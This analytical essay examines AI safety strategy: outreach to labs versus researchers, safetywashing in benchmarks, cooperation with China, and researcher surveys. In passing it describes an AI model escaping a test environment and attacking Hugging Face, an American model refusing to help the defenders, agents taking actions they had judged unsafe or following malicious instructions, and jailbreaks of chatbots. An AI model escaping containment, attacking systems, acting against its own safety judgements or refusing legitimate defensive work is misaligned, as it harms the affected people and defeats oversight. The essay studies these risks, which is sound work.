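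The case for concentrating on a few laboratories is stronger if only the most capable models are dangerous than if every model past a fixed level of capability is. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 45 and 148 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that American export rules once used, and that the number added each year will keep growing. It also forecasts that only 14 to 16 new models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest training run at the time, a number that stays roughly flat. The number of developers is smaller, since one company may train several models. A campaign aimed at a few laboratories will miss more dangerous models every year if the danger is a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, because every model past that level is dangerous, whoever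 trained it. If the danger is a system that can defeat every defence, including those run by other AI systems, only the leading developers matter, and there will still be few of them.

Open-weight models make the fixed-level case more pressing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that they have lagged the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, on an index of general capability. Defenders of concentration can reply that few organisations train good open-weight models either, so the number of laboratories to visit grows from three to perhaps ten. That is a fair point about training, but nobody has a list of the people who could remove a model's safeguards once it is public.

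No one can predict which researchers will matter in five years. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, then a professor at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students published a paper on recognising objects in images. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind were soon bidding for the three of them, and that Google won at $44 million. A campaign confined to the leading companies of 2011 would have missed them. Universities also train the people whom the laboratories will hire next, so a course for doctoral students may reach the laboratory staff of 2030. Someone who expects the decisive systems in the 2030s will find such a course very useful, while someone who expects them in two years will see little use in it. Much of the disagreement about whom to engage probably comes from different expectations about when these systems will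 arrive.

### Do warnings recruit builders?

Persuading people that AI could be catastrophic usually requires persuading them that it will be enormously powerful, and some ambitious people who accept this will want to build it themselves. The usual evidence for this is the founding of three of the leading laboratories.

In 2010 Demis Hassabis and two colleagues in Britain were looking for money to build artificial general intelligence. According to Metz and colleagues, who interviewed more than 80 executives and scientists for the New York Times, all three were connected to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher at the centre of a community that worried about such machines. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm put £1.4 million into the new company, DeepMind. Elon Musk invested after Hassabis pointed out that superintelligent machines could follow people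 to Mars.

Google bought DeepMind. Elon Musk, who had fallen out with Google's chief executive, Larry Page, over whether AI would destroy humanity, then helped to found OpenAI in late 2015. Windows Central reports that emails released in a lawsuit show that founders of OpenAI feared DeepMind's Demis Hassabis would use AI to become a "dictator". Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's work on large language models, objected that a deal with Microsoft was making the company too commercial. He left with others to start Anthropic in 2021, planning to build AI under very tight controls. Within about two years Anthropic had accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

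These cases show that warnings can help to start a laboratory, and that people who believe AI is dangerous can conclude that they should build it themselves. They do not show how often this happens, because they come to mind only through the companies' success, and nobody has counted the people who heard the same warnings and went into safety research or stayed away from AI altogether. The motives were mixed. Hassabis already wanted to build general intelligence when he met Thiel, and Musk was angry at losing DeepMind as well as frightened. The bidding for Hinton suggests that large companies would have pursued AI without any warnings, though they might have moved more slowly. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google hurried to catch up. If OpenAI brought that race forward by a few years, and fear of AI was a main reason for OpenAI's existence, the warnings had a serious downside. Any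 estimate of how much later the race would have started without them is a guess.

This history is an odd argument against broad engagement, however, because hardly any of it involved lecturers, conference papers or ordinary engineers. The warnings reached founders and billionaires at parties, dinners and private lunches, which is much closer to what advocates of concentration propose. If anything, the history is a reason to be careful about private talks with people who can afford to start a laboratory.

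In 2025 three employees of Epoch AI, which had received money from funders worried about AI risk, left to found Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI systems and aims to automate the whole economy. The founders had openly doubted the standard arguments about catastrophe. They expected AI to be very powerful but not especially dangerous. A warning that convinces people only that AI will be powerful could therefore be worse than no warning.

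Some people in the AI safety community have raised similar objections to MATS, which pairs would-be safety researchers with experienced mentors. They complained that it trained more people than there were jobs, that some of them would end up improving AI capabilities, and that newcomers who deferred to their mentors would lower the quality of the field's thinking. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, replied that the typical participant was already a graduate student in computer science, mathematics or physics and would probably have worked in AI anyway. MATS also discouraged the merely ambitious by offering grants well below the pay for an industry internship and requiring applicants to engage seriously with safety questions. In response to the complaint about jobs, Kidd noted that some alumni had founded organisations, such as Apollo Research, that then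 hired others.

The reply about graduate students applies even more strongly to the wider research community, whose members already work in machine learning, so outreach cannot recruit them to AI. It could still move someone from harmless work on image generation to a frontier laboratory's training team. The barriers to entry support the case for broad engagement less well, because MATS avoids the problem by staying narrow.

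### When safety becomes a label

If safety brings grants and prestige, researchers have a reason to apply the word to whatever they were already doing. Hendrycks, who wanted over a third of the machine learning community to work on safety, later helped measure this problem. In *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), he and his co-authors asked whether a model's score on a safety benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks, measures anything beyond how capable the model is. They use "safetywashing" to mean misrepresenting capability improvements as safety progress. More broadly, the term covers work that mainly improves a reputation.

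Ren and colleagues collected scores on 12 capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, for 26 models tuned for chat and 27 that were not. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. For the chat models this combination captured 71 per cent of the variation, so they used it as a general capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship, and a negative number means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

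| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
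| Resisting automated attempts to bypass safeguards | TAP | −0.43 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.86 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks also correlated closely with capability, so a company could raise its score on them by training a larger model and call that model safer.

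The choice of formula can produce this effect. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. A common measure of calibration, the Brier score, adds the error in the model's stated confidence to a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 60 per cent confidence. Its confidence error is zero and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Another model is right 90 per cent of the time but always states 80 per cent confidence. Its confidence error is 0.1² = 0.01, the second term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and its Brier score is 0.10. Lower is better, so the second model gets the better score even though it is less well calibrated. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation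 of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of the confidence error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

A benchmark can still be useful when the correlation is high. If capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off, and a method that makes a particular model more truthful without making it more capable is still progress. Ren and colleagues are concerned with where extra effort should go, since larger models will improve these scores anyway. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

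Two examples are the study's closest evidence on whether wider adoption causes the dilution. Early researchers on robustness to corrupted images proposed measures that controlled for capability, but follow-up work drifted towards measures that did not. BBQ, a test of social bias, included a set of questions with clear answers only for comparison, but Google DeepMind and other developers reported scores on that set as a safety result. Good practice faded in both cases as others took up the tests, though in the BBQ case a frontier laboratory was among those responsible. Ren and colleagues also blame specialists' tendency to count a paper as safety work if a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it. The tests for supervising advanced AI that correlated so highly with capability belonged to a line of research that was popular at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but had drawn little interest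 elsewhere, so keeping the field small would not have prevented the problem.

Later studies found weaknesses in safety benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to test the same thing often ranked models quite differently. BBQ's accuracy score, which is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, produced rankings closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, found that 79 per cent score safety only as pass or fail, ignoring how severe a failure would be.

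Tests of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, give less evidence that making models more capable makes them safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety when it had the chance to misuse tools. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites several tests in which agents identified an action as unsafe and took it anyway, and some early evidence that more capable models misbehave more.

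These correlations can be fragile. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a preprint by independent researchers, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could recognise harmless records of agent behaviour as harmless. Success correlated with scores on a general knowledge test at 0.85 across nine models, but at only 0.16 across 20. They also found that a program which always answered "unsafe" would outscore five of 21 real models on one benchmark's headline measure. Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models are a better basis than nine, but still not a large sample.

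The wider research community supplied much of this criticism. Desai and colleagues, who work mostly at universities and Microsoft Research, found that a popular bias test was partly a reasoning test, and they didn't need a frontier laboratory's permission to do so. If outsiders understood nothing about safety research, only the laboratories could review their own work.

### Backlash and dangerous ideas

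A bad first encounter may leave a researcher more hostile than before. A speaker who knows less machine learning than the audience, or who implies that the audience's work may kill everyone, gives researchers a reason to dismiss the subject and to warn their students off it. At a party in July 2015, Musk told Page that machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. They stopped speaking soon afterwards. But they were friends with strong views and large egos, so their quarrel is weak evidence of how a typical researcher responds to a seminar. Surveys and experiments are better evidence.

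The damage would also be hard to contain, since researchers may not distinguish a careful advocate from a careless one. But even if advocates stay quiet, newspapers, company executives and politicians will still talk about AI catastrophe constantly, and a researcher who hears about it only from them may reasonably take it for marketing or a bid for favourable regulation. A colleague who can discuss a specific failure in a specific model would probably make a better first impression. These points support having fewer and better-prepared speakers, but they don't justify speaking only to laboratories.

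Spreading some ideas can be dangerous because they are correct. A method for getting past a model's safeguards helps attackers as well as the engineers who need to fix those safeguards. Publicity can also help competitors decide what to work on. In 2020 OpenAI researchers, several of whom later founded Anthropic, published "scaling laws", which describe how predictably a language model improves with more data, more computing power and greater size. Rivals could take them as a reason to spend more. Such findings are a good reason to limit some publications and to share some test results privately with the developers concerned. But broad engagement would mostly spread skills such as reporting a near miss or testing for sycophancy, and the danger of other findings has little bearing on whether to teach those skills to a doctoral student. Restricting dangerous ideas also requires somebody to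 judge which ones are dangerous, and people in a small group with the same assumptions may all make the same mistake.

### What would settle the dispute

The first question is how concentrated dangerous capability stays. Computing power and general indices measure this only indirectly. A better measure would be the number of months between the first model that can do something dangerous, such as copying itself and evading shutdown, and the first open-weight model that can do the same. If the gap grew to several years, or developers stopped releasing such open-weight models, it would make sense to concentrate on the laboratories. If the gap stayed near four months, good habits at a few laboratories could give the world some time to prepare but would not protect it for long.

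The other unknown is how outreach affects careers. Kidd estimated that one additional typical MATS participant working on safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capability researchers. On that estimate, a programme that brings new people into AI does more good than harm if more than about 9 to 17 per cent of them end up in safety. But Kidd was defending his own programme, and the estimate is his judgement. If instead a recruit to capability did twice as much harm as a recruit to safety did good, the share would have to exceed 67 per cent.

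Measuring the real share would require following people who narrowly got into such a programme and people who narrowly missed, then comparing their work several years later. Job titles would not be enough, because frontier laboratories employ both safety and capability researchers and, as the benchmark studies show, some work labelled as safety mainly improves capability. An average could also mislead, because one participant who later founded a successful AI company might outweigh all the others, and a study of a few hundred people could easily miss that person.

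## Objections to working with Chinese researchers

Someone can favour reaching ordinary machine learning researchers in Europe and America and still think that working with researchers in China is a mistake. American security analysts worry that shared safety research will strengthen a rival's companies and armed forces. Other critics expect it to achieve nothing, because they believe the Chinese government means something different by "safety" and Chinese scientists cannot change the Communist Party's mind. Some people who want AI safety to flourish in China fear that visible foreign support would ruin its reputation there.

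### How safety research can help a rival

A method that makes a model obey its developer works for any developer, including a hostile one. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can train a model to promote Communist Party ideology as easily as to respect freedom. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can be used to train a model to do so better. In a few cases, interpretability research has suggested more efficient designs, which are especially useful to Chinese developers because American export controls limit their supply of advanced chips.

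Safety also makes a system more usable. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which let people drive faster. A commander who would keep an unreliable model away from weapons might trust a somewhat more reliable one. If a technique makes a system 25 per cent less likely to fail per use, but people then use it over a third more often for equally dangerous tasks, total failures go up.

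The strongest case for worrying about who would benefit is in Remler's *Red Lines* (2026), an assessment of Chinese AI for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to help with intelligence work, and Remler argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political room to refuse the Party. In one set of data on AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024, 70 per cent of the winners were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership. A partner's civilian status therefore offers little protection. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) makes a similar complaint, accusing MIT, Stanford, Oxford and other universities of working extensively with laboratories that belong to China's surveillance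 apparatus.

Remler considers Chinese models a threat, whether or not American ones are better. Seven Chinese developers make systems that can already help with parts of a cyberattack. Many of these are open-weight models, so American defenders cannot cut off an attacker's access. DeepSeek's R1 refused harmful requests about hacking less than half as often as comparable American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Chinese developers have released stronger models since those tests.

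These results are also a reason to want Chinese developers to adopt better safeguards. A filter that stops a criminal from getting help with a cyberattack doesn't help the Chinese army, which can run its own copy without the filter. But Remler notes that removing the safeguards from an open-weight model costs very little, so better safeguards at DeepSeek would stop careless users more reliably than determined ones.

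One reply is that China's skilled researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway. RAND accepts that there is some truth in this, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. The reply is much stronger for methods that are already public. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has been in the open literature for years, so refusing to discuss it with a Chinese colleague would not keep anything secret.

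### Which topics are safer to share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines what could go wrong in four areas of joint work. Cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage. Relying on expert judgement rather than measurements, Bucknall and colleagues considered verification and protocols easier areas for cooperation than shared infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident.

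Verification still carries some risk. A partner could plant a hidden flaw in the verification tools and use it to fake compliance, and inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips may also learn how its owners protect it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws. Protocols mostly contain what both sides already know, and nobody needs access to a model to draft them. Their risk is political, because countries use international standards to favour their own companies.

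Evaluations are a harder case because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model to learn how much harm it could do. Telling language models to "think step by step" made them better at many tasks, so a testing trick like this can also improve a product. A good test for a dangerous capability also helps anyone trying to build that capability measure their progress.

Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, propose that the two countries share how to run a test but keep the findings and the specific tactics secret. The countries could discuss how to organise a red team, or how to study safely whether AI helps people with laboratory work, using harmless substitutes for dangerous substances. They would not exchange the prompts that made a model misbehave. They could also discuss the filters and usage limits that surround a model, but nothing that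 requires access to its inner workings.

Together, these analyses suggest the following order, from safest to most dangerous. The middle rows are close, and the risk depends heavily on how detailed the exchange is.

| Topic | Main danger in sharing it |
|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary, incident definitions and reporting forms | Countries may shape the standards to suit their own companies |
| Risk-management procedures | People may trust AI with more dangerous tasks |
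| Ways to verify claims about models and training runs | Hidden flaws; inspectors may learn secrets |
| How to organise tests; filters and usage limits around a model | Talks may drift into specific methods of attack |
| Shared computing clusters | A partner may use them to build more capable systems |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities, with the methods that bring them out | They can help someone build those capabilities |
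| Unpublished alignment and interpretability methods | They may make a rival's models better or cheaper |

Most safety culture practices fall in the first two rows. Teaching a Chinese laboratory to record near misses, or to decide in advance which test result would stop a release, reveals little about how to build a better model. The transfer objection is much more serious for joint research on alignment. The objection also rests on the assumption that knowledge flows mainly from America to China, but RAND points out that all three AI regulations China had at the time of its writing required some form of incident reporting, and that American officials could learn from how that reporting worked.

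*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a similar list of topics on which rivals can cooperate at little risk, though it cites Bucknall and colleagues and so is not independent support. It also includes some risk evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues had considered harder to cooperate on.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) offers a rule of thumb for borderline cases: if a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to have it. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody can yet measure safety that precisely, and Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks largely track capability. It also leaves out the seatbelt problem, because it doesn't account for what people use a model for once it is safer.

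### When "safety" means information control

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. In Chinese AI policy it has usually referred to public order and social stability. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. Remler goes further and calls China's AI rules an instrument of political control. The rules require models to "reflect socialist core values" and give the authorities access to training data. Remler calls people who want to cooperate with Beijing on shared risks "willfully ignorant" of this.

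Alex Colville of the China Media Project doubts that even sincere scientists can push against the government's priorities. In late 2025, he pointed to a new safety framework from China's internet regulator. The framework used phrases familiar from Western AI safety, and according to an official commentary, it would win international trust and help Chinese AI expand abroad. The China Media Project also got DeepSeek's and Alibaba's chatbots to give instructions for making drugs and weapons, using a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. Despite regulating AI so heavily, China had apparently left a basic safety problem unsolved.

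Alvin Wang Graylin found support for this view at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, Asia Society, 2026), he reports that people close to China's regulators described safety as security and information control. He also sets out the sceptic's argument that Beijing is offering to give up little, while Washington could give up a lot by agreeing to requests such as removing Chinese companies from American sanctions lists. The sceptic also argues that cooperation might make censorship more respectable.

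Graylin answers that this case is "right about motive but wrong about consequence". He would judge an arrangement by whether it improves on the present situation and gives each side a new way to check on the other. A shared vocabulary for incidents and a set of tests that both countries recognise would meet both conditions, even if China agreed to them for selfish reasons. He cites the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which the American and Soviet navies used to avoid collisions while they remained enemies.

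That answer works better for shared tests than for Graylin's other proposal, a trial removal of some companies from the sanctions lists. He considers this easy to reverse, but the companies would keep anything they bought in the meantime. Sheehan would refuse any such bargain. He thinks a government that takes up safety as a half-hearted concession will not do it well, and that the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want looser chip controls. Removal from the lists was the request Graylin heard most often, so the Americans could face that situation.

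Both sides sound too certain about whether Chinese researchers can influence the Party. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that Xi Jinping does not set all policy and that intellectuals help to shape it. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* says that academics, journalists and company researchers follow foreign debates and bring them into the drafting of regulations. Sheehan (2024), *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, reports that Beijing's concern about safety had already risen, though it remained tied to competition and technological progress. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference as Graylin, saw a further change in 2026 and heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". However, a speech is weak evidence of researchers' influence, and the Carnegie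 Endowment found the China AI Safety and Development Association's exact relationship with the government unclear.

Open-weight models may provide a better test of the scientists' influence. Colville thought China could not reverse its support for them, even on safety grounds, because they were too important to its national strategy. Graylin notes that in July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, but laboratory leaders told him they had felt no such pressure. If the government does impose limits, the policy is less fixed than Colville thought, but the motive might only be to keep valuable technology at home. Evidence of the scientists' influence would be much stronger if officials withheld a model because it had failed a safety test.

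Engagement can be useful even if the Party never listens. An engineer can fix a known weakness in a chatbot without a new policy from Beijing. Sheehan adds that a conversation can show whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger. If Chinese officials claim to test for it, Americans can ask how the tests work and judge the answers rather than take the claim on trust.

### Does China's political system make accidents more likely?

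In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at CNAS, argue that AI accidents are a greater danger in China than anywhere else. Their first reason is China's optimism about AI. Nearly four in five people there thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. Drexel and Kelley attribute the gap partly to what they call disaster amnesia, in which the state censors news of accidents, so the public cannot demand reform and the next company repeats the mistake. China is also trying to overtake a leader, and they think challengers usually take more risks than incumbents.

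They also argue that local officials hide problems until they are much worse, because officials who report them may lose their jobs. In 2002 the authorities covered up the SARS outbreak for about four months. China then spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent another cover-up, but after the first recorded COVID-19 case it still took weeks to acknowledge that people could infect one another. The new systems gave officials a way to report outbreaks but didn't make it safe to use, an example of the gap Schein described between a culture's visible parts and its assumptions.

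The examples are serious, but Drexel and Kelley chose them to make a case, and democracies have also ignored warnings, as NASA did with Challenger. A survey of the public is weak evidence about engineers. One of the most alarming AI accidents of 2026 began in the United States, when an OpenAI model escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Kristy Loke, another contributor to the Asia Society report, the defenders used a Chinese model after an American one refused to help. This does not fit the claim that the worst danger is in China, but it is consistent with the argument about bad news, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack and everyone else could learn from it.

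If Drexel and Kelley are right, foreigners have strong reason to distrust Chinese assurances, but also to improve Chinese practice, since a pathogen or a self-copying program would not stay in China. Their proposals reflect both. They want to restrict China's access to research that it could easily turn into weapons, and to monitor its laboratories for signs of trouble. They also want the United States to promote global safety standards, which would do little for Chinese safety if nobody in China helped to write or apply them. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Drexel doubts that China would follow such norms without solid verification. Kelley replies that a norm at least provides something concrete to judge behaviour against.

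Their argument also helps identify what kind of engagement could work. Foreigners should not depend on Chinese colleagues to report accidents privately, because whistleblowers in China have essentially no protection. Safeguards that work without anyone reporting bad news would be more useful, as would tests on open-weight models, which outsiders can run without China's permission. Accidents during development would still be hidden.

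### When foreign support becomes a liability

If an American foundation paid for safety groups at Chinese universities, a think tank in Beijing and an organisation to test Chinese models, officials could easily see this as an attempt to slow an industry that the Party considers vital. The Party has long feared foreign ideas. Remler cites a 2013 directive that warned against "universal values" and "Western constitutional democracy". Since 2017 foreign non-profit organisations have had to register with the police and find an official sponsor before they can open an office in mainland China. If the project went wrong, the foundation could leave, but a professor who had taken its money might lose students and access to officials, and colleagues might decide the whole subject was too risky.

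American politics shows how quickly this can happen. After Senator Sanders invited Xue Lan and Zeng Yi to his panel, Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, attacked him for letting foreigners tell Americans how to regulate AI. He compared it to asking Hugo Chávez, the former president of Venezuela, for economic advice. Bessent's former speechwriter then published an investigation into Chinese influence on opposition to data centres, according to Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*. The investigation, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), blames Chinese state media and foreign billionaires, among others, for a campaign against AI. The institute is an advocacy group, and many Americans oppose data centres for reasons unrelated to China. But if two guests appearing by video can provoke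 this reaction in Washington, a foreign-funded organisation would be an easy target in Beijing.

Still, Chinese audiences are not always hostile to Western ideas about AI risk. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes how AI Era, an influential Chinese technology outlet, covered Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI's dangers. The outlet summarised the essay faithfully and called Amodei "gentle and elegant", even though he supports chip controls. China's foreign ministry responded much more harshly to his call for a slowdown in September. Chinese readers may be interested in a warning even when their government resents the policy attached to it.

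*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* suggests that organising inspired by a foreign movement may fail. The post concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has supported much early work on AI safety. After more than five years of effort by the movement's Chinese members, the post's author saw no real AI safety field in China, and blamed a shortage of people who understood both the Western movement and Chinese technical research. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that importing a Western movement's identity along with its concerns is a mistake.

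The backlash objection applies mainly to foreign money and organisation, and much less to ordinary scientific work. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and that it stayed ahead in the rest of their data. Universities are familiar with Chinese professors publishing with American colleagues. Foreigners could further reduce the risk of backlash by letting Chinese institutions choose the topics and pay for the work. Hiding foreign money would be the worst choice, because its discovery would confirm officials' suspicions.

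### The suspicion that caution is a trick

Many Chinese researchers and officials suspect that Americans talk about the dangers of AI because they want China to slow down. Several people told Graylin that if the United States cared about safety, it would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power, because laboratories that are short of chips test less thoroughly. They also doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

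Some American writing gives Chinese researchers good reason to be suspicious. Remler says the most effective policies are those that "degrade China's overall capacity to develop and use AI". Drexel recommends chip restrictions to keep the most dangerous capabilities out of China's reach. Both may believe this would make the world safer, but a researcher in Beijing who reads them will reasonably wonder what an American colleague wants from a conversation about slowing down.

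The argument for supplying more chips is also self-interested, and a laboratory could use every extra chip to train a larger model. The argument would be more convincing if outsiders could check how much computing power went to safety tests, which is one reason to work on verification together. Americans would also be more credible if they asked Chinese laboratories only for precautions that American laboratories already take.

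Graylin thinks proposals about loss of control are unlikely to make progress with Chinese regulators, and recommends starting with the risk that criminals and terrorists might use AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. That would arouse less suspicion, but it leaves out loss of control, the danger that most worries many advocates of engagement. Some American visitors have raised it anyway. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a trip to China shortly before the Trump–Xi summit in May, during which they argued openly that loss of control was among the most consequential risks of the time. They travelled as researchers rather than government representatives, so their hosts could discuss the subject without negotiating over it.

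## What machine learning researchers believe about AI risk

Anyone planning to raise loss of control with researchers in any country should first find out what they already think. Several groups have asked them since 2016. Most machine learning researchers want more safety research, and about half put the chance of human extinction or something comparable at 10 per cent or more when asked for a number in a questionnaire. Yet hardly any name such a catastrophe when asked what worries them most.

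### The main surveys

Support for safety work was common before ChatGPT. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues wrote to 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and 524 of them (17 per cent) answered at least some questions. Of these, 68 per cent wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. A similar survey in 2016 found 47 per cent, but it defined safety more narrowly, as work aimed mainly at reducing risk, and gave long-term existential risk as an example. The 2019 definition covered anything that makes systems more robust, more trustworthy or better at doing what their operators intend, so part of the 21-point rise may come from the broader definition.

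Zhang and colleagues also asked researchers to rate, from 0 to 3, how much they would trust various institutions to shape advanced AI in the public interest. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2, the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Respondents working in the United States gave the American military 0.73, less than half the public's rating of 1.56. Researchers will therefore probably be more receptive to an invitation from a scientific society than to one from a defence ministry.

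Many respondents accepted limits on their own work. Fifty-nine per cent thought research institutions should discuss possible harms before publishing risky work, and 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their employer decided to build lethal autonomous weapons. Resigning is much harder than saying in a survey that one would, but in 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon project, and the company did not renew the contract.

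The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed conference authors in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It published the latest results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at five leading conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

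In one question, respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very high numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

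Despite these numbers, researchers disagreed about what to do. When they were asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose faster, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent slower. Seventy-two per cent supported more safety research, but only 46 per cent thought that powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83 per cent for false information such as deepfakes. If both figures hold for the same people, at least a quarter of researchers want more safety research without being very worried about AI with badly set goals, the danger that most concerns many advocates of engagement.

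Surveys give a different impression when researchers answer in their own words. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 questionnaires from the summer of 2024 that included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered it, about 11 per cent named malicious use, 10 per cent misuse, 9 per cent misinformation and 7 per cent jobs. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, fewer than the 5 per cent who named hype. When asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87 per cent thought the benefits were at least as great.

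A researcher can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about deepfakes, which are already here. The coding also explains part of the gap, because O'Donovan and colleagues separately counted another 4 per cent who wrote about alignment and control. Even so, someone who seriously put the chance of human extinction at one in ten would usually mention it. Many of the percentages in the AI Impacts surveys are probably quick guesses by people who rarely think in probabilities, rather than beliefs that affect how they work.

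### Two ways to ask when machines will replace people

AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task, and others when they will be able to do every job. Under the definitions VentureBeat reports, machines must be able to do each task or job without help, and do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

In the survey of December 2024, researchers gave machines an even chance of reaching the milestone for all tasks by 2042 and the one for all occupations by 2098. The gap was even wider in 2023, when the dates were 2047 and 2116. The two milestones should arrive at about the same time, because occupations consist of tasks. A nurse's job, for example, includes taking blood, noticing that a patient looks worse and calming a relative. If machines can do each of the job's tasks better and more cheaply, they can do nearly all of the job.

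According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. Perhaps "tasks" makes respondents think of translating a page or writing a program, which machines already do well, while "occupations" makes them think of a hospital with no nurses. An advocate who cites 2042 to show that time is short should expect a well-read sceptic to cite 2098 from the same survey.

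Estimates of extinction risk depend less on the wording, at least when respondents give a probability in every version. In 2023 the median answers to the three versions of the direct question were 5 or 10 per cent. In a separate question, respondents divided 100 per cent among possible outcomes of advanced AI for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. IFLScience reports that 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, compared with 41 to 51 per cent on the direct question.

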